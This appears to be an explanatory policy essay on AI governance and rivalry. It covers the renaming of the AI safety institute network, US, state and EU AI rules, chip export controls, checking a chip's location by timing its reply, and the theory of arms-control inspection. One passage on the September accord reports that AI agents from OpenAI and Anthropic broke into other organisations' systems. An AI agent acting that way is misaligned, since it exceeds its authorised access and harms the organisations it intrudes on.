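In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members stayed the same, and Britain became its coordinator. The word "risk" does not appear in the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Ministers justified the network's work on the grounds of public trust, which they said would help people adopt AI.

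The day-to-day work changed less than the stated purpose. Members were already comparing ways to test models and have kept doing so. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting in Seoul and a joint document on good practice. The new name may have helped keep the United States as a member, since Vance had mocked talk of safety and Lutnick had just removed the word from his own institute's name, but the members did not give this as a reason.

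### Rules passed despite the race

State legislators kept passing laws after the Senate vote. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the grounds that the country was in a race with its adversaries. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and the state settled its final text in 2026. The act will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents from January 2027. California has had a similar law since January 2026.

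California's law does less than SB 1047, an earlier bill that opponents said would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the later law relies mainly on disclosure. The argument about losing to China may have helped weaken the rules, even though it didn't stop them. Newsom himself, however, objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

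In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must test them for safety and report incidents, and the rules cover American companies that sell in Europe. But EU lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to give companies more time.

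The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a harder case because Trump signed it himself. The other signatories included Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Their companies promised to:

- monitor the capabilities and alignment of their most advanced models during training and use, alignment meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its designers' intentions
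- commission independent assessments
- set up independent board committees to receive the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes any problems

They also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

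The signatories call the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor compliance. The accord also commits the signatories to preserving the American technological advantage, and Amodei said at the ceremony that "we can win safely". So the president accepted safety promises without giving up the race. Days later he created a Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States ahead. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it will also review how companies report breaches.

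### Other explanations

Party politics explains the American reversal better than rivalry does. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China and also wrote safety rules. In his farewell address, which Abiri cites, Biden said that America must lead China in AI and that, without safeguards, AI could create new threats. Trump faced the same rival but cancelled the order. Lutnick's complaint about "censorship" was an attack on Biden's policies, as was much of the Trump administration's hostility to work on bias.

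In Britain, economic growth explains more than rivalry does. The government put "growth" in the title of its announcement about the institute, and it delayed its AI bill over fears about investment. The two motives can be hard to separate, since a minister who worries about losing investment is also thinking about Britain's position relative to other countries. But the minister may be worried about losing a data centre to an ally such as France.

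Industry lobbying matters too, though companies don't always want less government. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws and offered a voluntary partnership in return. By August 2026 it was urging policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money. A company that already shares its models with the government loses little by supporting a stronger centre, and might prefer federal testing to separate rules in fifty states.

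Incidents and public opinion probably did more than any of these to bring about the September accord. The rogue agents were new, whereas Trump had been talking about the race for years. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having the most advanced models, and midterm elections were only weeks away.

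The clearest sign of rivalry is that in 2025 Lutnick told the American centre, a testing laboratory, to measure the state of international competition. Party politics could explain why he dropped the word "safety", and lobbying could explain why he wanted the centre to oppose foreign regulation, but neither explains this duty. Kyle announced no such duty for the British institute when he renamed it four months earlier.

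## How did control of computing power become a tool against a rival?

A government that cares about its relative position can speed up its own developers or slow down its rival's. The United States has tried to slow China down mainly by controlling chips. It began in 2022 with chips sold to China, and by November 2026 its controls also covered chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet in other countries.

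### From chip sales to rented computing

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, began requiring licences to export advanced chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. In a later announcement, BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with the rules because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. In October 2023, BIS stopped judging chips by the speed of their connections to other chips and began judging them by performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An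 Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that BIS also extended licensing to more than 40 countries to stop shipments to China through third parties.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published a week before it left office in January 2025, went much further. It required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that could still receive chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused licences. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps on computing power. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, compares the system to Allied rationing in the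 First World War.

Officials justified the rule partly by warning that malicious actors could use advanced models for cyberattacks and human rights abuses. They also worried about Chinese companies using data centres abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel says that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of the new Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

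In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the rule, Trump's officials announced that they would withdraw it. They said it would burden American firms and offend the countries it placed in the second tier.

The administration still used export controls. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules. Nvidia told investors that the government was worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The decision led to write-offs of $5.5 billion at Nvidia and $800 million at AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In July the administration let H20 sales resume, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue.

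In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. He said the sales would support American jobs and that the government would take 25% of the revenue. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS began reviewing licence applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. The approvals are hard to reconcile with the military reason that officials gave in 2022. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

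On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access. A Chinese company that can't import chips can rent them in Malaysia and send its work there over the internet. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from using such rentals to get round its existing restrictions, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. The rule has several parts:

- Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
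- The rule also covers chips that are already installed. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts giving a Chinese company that much computing power needs permission, even if it bought the chips legally for other customers.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence. American companies there are exempt if they report every month, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.
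- The Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) names the new rule after the one it replaced. The comparison is fair because Trump's officials had returned to the problem of overseas data centres, though they did not cap each country worldwide.

The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill that would let it regulate such services, which suggests it thought it lacked the authority. BIS's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, which WilmerHale's lawyers take as a sign of disagreement within the government.

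Export law can also apply to AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans.

### Three bills in the defence package

Commerce can loosen any of these rules without asking Congress. In late 2026 members of both parties tried to change that through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. They wanted to attach three measures:

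- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require a way of checking that exported AI chips haven't gone to a country such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the official cost estimate, expects BIS to need ten more staff and $12 million by 2031.
- The AI Overwatch Act would restrict the sale of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. As introduced in the House, it gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.
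- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. If negotiations failed, Washington would apply its own controls to foreign companies' sales.

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully to keep a similar measure out of the defence bill, but its position was much weaker a year later. In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. The company says it complies with export law, and Beijing called the spying allegation unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export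 controls in defense bill* (2026).

All three bills predated the story. Their sponsors cited the story as a reason to act, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections also helped. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported in early December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, had agreed to include the measures in the final package. Negotiators hadn't yet released the text, and Congress still had to pass the package.

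Accounts of the late drafts differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Eastland also reports that negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

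### Finding a chip by timing its reply

The Chip Security Act leaves Commerce to choose how to check on chips. The newest option, location verification, works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and records which key belongs to which chip. Advanced AI chips already have such keys.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
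3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Another computer closer to the server can't answer for the chip, because it doesn't have the key. A recording of an old answer won't work either, because the number is new each time.
5. The server halves the time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

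Light travels about 300 km per millisecond through empty space and 200 km through optical fibre. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal took no more than 5 milliseconds each way. The chip must then be within 1,500 km of the server, or within about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, gives an example with measured delays. A signal between Tokyo and a server in Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, which shows that a chip in Tokyo is within 933 km of the server if the signal travels through fibre. The chip can't be in Shanghai, which is more than 1,300 km from Osaka. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, which shows only that a chip there is within 4,848 km of the server. That delay gives officials a reason to investigate, though it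 doesn't prove the chip is in China.

They could more safely use the speed of light in empty space, since no smuggler's signal can travel faster. But the check would then show only that the Tokyo chip was within 1,400 km of Osaka. That range just includes Shanghai, so the chip's honest owner would fail. Based on a moderate number of trials, the IAPS researchers thought this problem might affect more than half of cases. A server in Tokyo would solve it in this example. The system's accuracy therefore depends heavily on having servers close to where the chips are supposed to be, especially near China.

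A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is almost no evidence that it is far away, because the operator can add a delay and internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes data travelling about 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests a related method on rented chips. The method located one chip within 270 km of its declared site and another within 44 km, but it assumes that the operator cooperates.

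IAPS estimated that a basic location verification system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the value of the chips.

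Determined governments could probably still defeat the system, for example with unusually fast private connections or by taking over a landmark server. IAPS compares it to a spam filter, which is useful because it stops most unwanted mail. A company that fears losing its supply of chips is easier to deter than an intelligence service.

### Audits and company statements

An early draft of the Chip Security Act on the House Rules Committee website also lists on-site audits and periodic certifications by American companies.

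| Method | What it involves | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Inspectors visit the buyer and count the chips | Finds chips that are switched off | Expensive, and chips can move between visits |
| Company certification | An American company that still controls the chips states that it can account for them all | Needs little new technology | Depends on the company's honesty and records |
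| Timed reply | Servers check each running chip's distance | Cheap and nearly continuous | Can't find chips in a crate or a warehouse |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends checking timing first, then using a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. That would suit BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. In September, the research group CSET found that timed replies were also the cheapest option in the bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

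In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman points out that the audit option in the March text requires "periodic" audits but doesn't say they must be unannounced. A buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can bring chips back for the day. Rehman also found that lawmakers had extended the deadline for the first checks from 180 days to a year after the act becomes law.

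None of the three methods would have caught the Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips were where they were supposed to be. To enforce the November rule, officials have to know who the customer is, so data centres must investigate who owns the companies that rent from them.

### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill and once worked as a physicist and chip designer, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives reacted differently in private technical discussions, saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia never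 put this in writing and didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

Foster has an interest in showing that his bill would work, but Nvidia has since given his case some support. On 30 November it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips they have and where the chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

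Nvidia can evidently track the chips of customers who cooperate. The trade group's word "untested" is more reasonable if it refers to smugglers who try to fool the system, since nobody has run such a system against them on a global scale. But the bill only asks for reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable", and Commerce could use audits where timing checks don't work.

The industry also objects that foreign buyers might avoid American chips if they think the US government is watching them. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the trade group ITI calls foreign worries about American technology unfounded but says the bill would make them worse, particularly if it led to checks on what customers use the chips for.

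### Beijing's suspicion of the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it could resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors and argued that both were bad ideas. Transformer explains that locating a chip by timing its reply to a landmark server requires neither. The timing reveals the chip's approximate location and nothing about its work.

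Chinese officials still had some reason to worry about an American off switch, though more in future chips than in the H20. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up if they lacked the right export licence. The Chip Security Act doesn't include that requirement, but Foster said in November 2026 that he would propose operating licences for advanced chips next year. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

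The dispute also gave Beijing a security argument for having Chinese companies buy Chinese chips, which it already wanted. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the same agency had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. But in January 2026 Beijing let three of its largest technology companies buy H200s, according to a Reuters report cited by the *Washington Examiner*. Its AI companies needed foreign chips, but buying them reduced demand for domestic ones.

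### Did the controls slow China or help it?

Chinese companies' behaviour is good evidence that the controls hurt them. A *Financial Times* investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in three months of 2025, and companies wouldn't pay smugglers if domestic chips were as good. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* concludes that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. Nvidia maintains that the detected smuggling is trivial compared with the capacity China already has. If so, better tracking would change little, though Nvidia benefits from that conclusion.

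The case that the controls helped China rests partly on Huawei's sales. A former congressman who opposes the three bills writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He compares this growth to what followed a 1998 vote, in which he supported putting commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American controls.

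Huawei's figures cover the number of chips it sold but not their quality. It also isn't clear how much of its growth the American controls caused. Beijing was discouraging purchases from Nvidia at the same time, and it had been subsidising chipmakers long before 2022. But Chinese customers who can't rely on American supplies have an obvious reason to switch, so the controls probably sped up some of Huawei's growth.

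Both supporters and critics of the chip controls cite DeepSeek. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers have to use limited computing power more efficiently. Yet DeepSeek's H800 chips were designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Its success shows what a good team could do with chips that the first controls didn't block, but it is weaker evidence about the stricter controls that followed. Efficient methods also spread, so American companies with more chips can use them too.

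*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a review of historical studies that found no substantial evidence that Cold War export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. Controls on AI chips may work better because so few companies can make the chips or the machines that print their circuits.

The MATCH Act matters to this argument because controls on chips and controls on equipment have opposite effects on Chinese self-sufficiency. Chip controls increase demand for Chinese substitutes, while equipment controls limit how many China can make. Washington has used both since 2022. Together they have probably left Chinese developers with less computing power than they wanted and given Chinese chipmakers more customers. The size of either effect is uncertain because nobody can observe what China would have done with free access to American chips.

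*Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that successful controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

### A tool for one side or for both?

The United States and China could also use location checks to verify an agreement, such as a limit on the size of AI data centres. The distance calculation would be the same, but almost everything else about the checks would have to change.

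Under export controls, the US government makes the rule, an American company controls the keys, and American officials receive the results. The chips they want to locate are all abroad. A Chinese buyer who evades the location check gains computing power, and the Chinese government gains nothing if the check works. Under an agreement between the two countries, Chinese inspectors would also want to locate chips in Virginia, and both governments would want accurate results because each would be relying on the other's restraint.

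Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. American officials can trust keys that Nvidia installed, but Chinese officials would want proof that the device does nothing but report its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one possibility, a processor that both sides trust, sealed with the AI chip in a case that makes the chip destroy itself if anyone tampers with the case. Developing this might take one or two years, and producing it and fitting it to existing chips might take another. The security would also have to be much better than for catching smugglers, because a government may have more resources and less fear of being caught.

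Some researchers think the unilateral system would make a mutual one easier to build. Avellar sees export enforcement as a chance to test methods that later agreements could use. Rehman wants Commerce to keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is, partly because treaty inspectors could use it. A Cold War precedent is encouraging. Both superpowers developed spy satellites for their own purposes, and in 1972 they agreed to rely on them to verify limits on missiles and not to interfere with each other's. But each side had its own satellites, whereas China has no comparable way of checking chips in the United States.

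The unilateral system could also make international verification harder. After the H20 dispute, Beijing may treat any location check as an American attempt to contain China, even one it helped to design. And if tracking encourages Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, more of China's computing power will come from chips whose keys are not in any American registry, and inspectors could locate those chips only with Huawei's help.

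Export tracking probably makes this American system unusable in an agreement, since Beijing is unlikely to accept checks that Washington controls. The same method could still work if engineers from both countries could examine the design and if the checks covered both countries' chips. Foster's proposed operating licences would make that harder, because Washington really could switch off a chip that needs American permission to run.

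## Why do rivals resist the inspection that agreements need?

Rivals need inspection because they distrust each other, and the same distrust makes each suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Beijing's suspicion of the H20 chip is a recent example, but the problem is much older than AI. In 1951 CIA analysts considered what would happen if American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's armed forces. They concluded that frequent, unrestricted inspection would leave the Soviets fewer ways to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets.

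In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a general theory on this trade-off between transparency and security. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals that cut their spending together could keep the same balance of power for less money. They seldom do so, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government can prove its honesty by allowing inspections. They set out to explain why governments so often refuse to allow them.

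### What inspectors see besides violations

In their account, an agreement must make violations likely enough to be caught that cheating isn't worth the risk. It must also keep inspectors from learning so much that their own government would do better to break the agreement and exploit what they found. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also sees its defences and its other weapons.

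The great powers limited large warships in 1922 and 1930 without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so inspectors would have needed access to factories and depots. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks had fallen, which its political head called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany and didn't want the French to doubt that promise.

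In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam himself, so anyone who investigated the programmes might learn how to reach him. He had good reason to worry, since the CIA had reportedly penetrated inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to sensitive sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 invasion. Officials who already see a government as an enemy can easily mistake its fear of spying for evidence that it is breaking an agreement.

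### The trade-off in numbers

In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to race, each got 4 if both held back and 2 if both raced. Suppose they agree to hold back, but a country that cheats gets 5 if nobody notices and 2 if it is caught, because both countries then go back to racing. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 2*d* + 5(1 − *d*) on average, or 5 − 3*d*. Honesty is worth 4, so cheating is the worse choice once *d* exceeds one third.

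Now suppose that inspection exposes secrets, which lowers each country's payoff by *c* whether or not it cheats. An honest country gets 4 − *c* and a cheat gets 5 − 3*d* − *c*, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is still one third. But racing without an agreement gives each country 2, so the agreement is worth having only if *c* is below 2. The table applies this to three invented cases.

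| | Chance of detection without inspectors | Cost in secrets of raising it to 40% | Value of an agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships | 60% | None needed | 4 | Agreement without inspectors |
| Missiles on trucks | 10% | 0.5 | 3.5 | Agreement with inspectors |
| Weapons hidden in civilian industry | 5% | 2.5 | 1.5 | No agreement |

In the last case, both countries would keep an agreement if they had one, and both would prefer a payoff of 4 to a payoff of 2. They race anyway because the inspection needed to make restraint safe would harm them more than restraint would benefit them.

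The more a country could gain from undetected cheating, the higher the chance of detection must be. If undetected cheating were worth 10 instead of 5, that chance would have to exceed 75%. If it were worth 100, the chance would have to exceed about 98%. The required chance is still below 100%, so if inspection exposed no secrets, the countries could always find a level of inspection that worked. Coe and Vaynman prove a general version of this result. A country that could watch its rival perfectly, without disadvantage to either side, would see any cheating at once and be no worse off than it would have been without the agreement.

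The example treats exposed secrets only as a loss, but the other side may also gain from them. If American inspectors learned enough in China to make a renewed race worth more than 4 to the United States, Washington would have a reason to break the agreement. Beijing would foresee this and keep the inspectors out.

Inspectors' salaries and equipment matter much less in this theory because they are cheap compared with weapons. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar limit for a pause in AI development. In its model, the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. The model counts only resources, however, so it leaves out the harm from exposed secrets.

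Hostile language can make both requirements harder to meet. An official who believes a rival is preparing for conflict will want a higher chance of detecting violations, and will also worry more about each weakness the rival's inspectors might find.

### When civilian and military technology look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. Almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, so they look at two more specific properties. These are how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors can learn about many other things by examining a technology that is used everywhere. They assessed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, some in more than one period.

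| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and tanks: agreement possible if inspection is limited or unnecessary |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: agreement possible with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, spacecraft: a "dead zone" |

Civilian and military nuclear programs are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Yet many governments let international inspectors into their nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe argue that they accept this because the technology has narrow uses, so a visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspections for industrial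 espionage. But they also saw that inspections would assure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

Three rounds of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on limiting anti-satellite weapons failed. These weapons are hard to distinguish from other spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. During talks in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. By 1984, the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could reveal too much about other American systems.

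Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. An observer might have to examine the inside of an AI system to tell whether its purpose is military, and the same kind of system will run in weapons, offices and factories. This is a serious warning, but it is an extrapolation, because AI isn't among their 24 technologies. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons. They also judged the technologies already knowing how the negotiations had ended, although they used written criteria.

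A cap on all very large training runs, civilian and military alike, could also move AI out of the dead zone. Inspectors would not have to learn what each system is for, as they would under a ban on military AI. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicles. Spies could have checked it without inspectors, but it would have deprived civilians of cars and trucks. A cap on AI training would likewise be easier to check because it would also restrict useful civilian work.

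### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came in 1946, when only the United States had them. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, proposed international control of atomic energy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

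The financier Bernard Baruch revised the plan and presented it to a United Nations commission that June. Under his version, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities in every country, and its inspectors would search for secret ones. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after these controls were working. A few days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls.

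Soviet officials objected that the plan violated their country's sovereignty. In 1947 they accepted periodic inspection of declared mines and plants, but the Americans considered this too weak to find hidden ones.

The theory fits the dispute well. A handful of secret bombs could have changed the balance of power, so inspectors needed to search almost everywhere. But the Soviet Union was hurrying to build a bomb, and inspectors would have found the project. They might also have revealed Soviet targets to the United States, the only country with atomic bombs. The Americans risked much less, since they would have kept their bombs during the inspections.

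However, the Baruch Plan is a weak test of the theory, because it would probably have failed for other reasons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call its failure "overdetermined". The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world and trusted each other less and less, and by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb, he would have refused even an inspection that exposed nothing but his bomb program. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

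Later Soviet behaviour is better evidence. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report that Moscow rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights because it thought the Americans would use them to spy. It made the same objection to mandatory inspections under a nuclear test ban. But Soviet leaders evidently didn't oppose inspection in principle, since in 1959 they accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where inspections posed no threat to their other military secrets.

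### The missile treaty of 1987

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone couldn't track them.

In the first round of talks, which ended in 1983, the Americans proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and any place. The Soviets refused. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

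In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory. A sensor at its gate would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but the inspections only had to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile.

Inspectors also had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how they used a neutron detector to do this. The missiles looked the same from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. An inspector could identify the missile without opening it or seeing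 how the warheads worked.

The treaty also limited how long inspections could continue, which Vaynman and Volpe see as another way of protecting secrets. Inspections ended in 2001, and both countries then relied on their own intelligence. The United States left the treaty in 2019, 18 years after inspections ended, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

### What changed between 1946 and 1987

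The INF negotiators wanted to control a few kinds of missile, whereas Baruch wanted to control the nuclear industry from mining onward. By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union also had large nuclear arsenals that could survive an attack, so inspections were unlikely to help either side disarm the other. Satellites had already revealed many sites of the kind Stalin had been able to hide. Under the INF treaty, both sides destroyed missiles and admitted inspectors, while Baruch had asked the Soviets to admit inspectors before the Americans disarmed.

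Soviet leaders had also come to see inspection as less of a threat. According to Coe and Vaynman, the political leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev concluded that the armed forces were resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the balance of power.

Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West complicates the theory, because a leader who wants an agreement has a reason to discount his generals' warnings about spies. One who doesn't want an agreement can use the same warnings as an excuse. Officials' statements about the danger of inspection may therefore partly reflect their attitude to the agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that both sides must be open to an agreement in principle before anyone can work out how to enforce it.

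Vaynman has since given more weight to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that the uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. The INF Treaty fits that argument and the trade-off theory equally well. But the narrower inspections probably still mattered, because the Americans also had secrets to protect and had the same president in both rounds.

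### What an inspection of a data centre could expose
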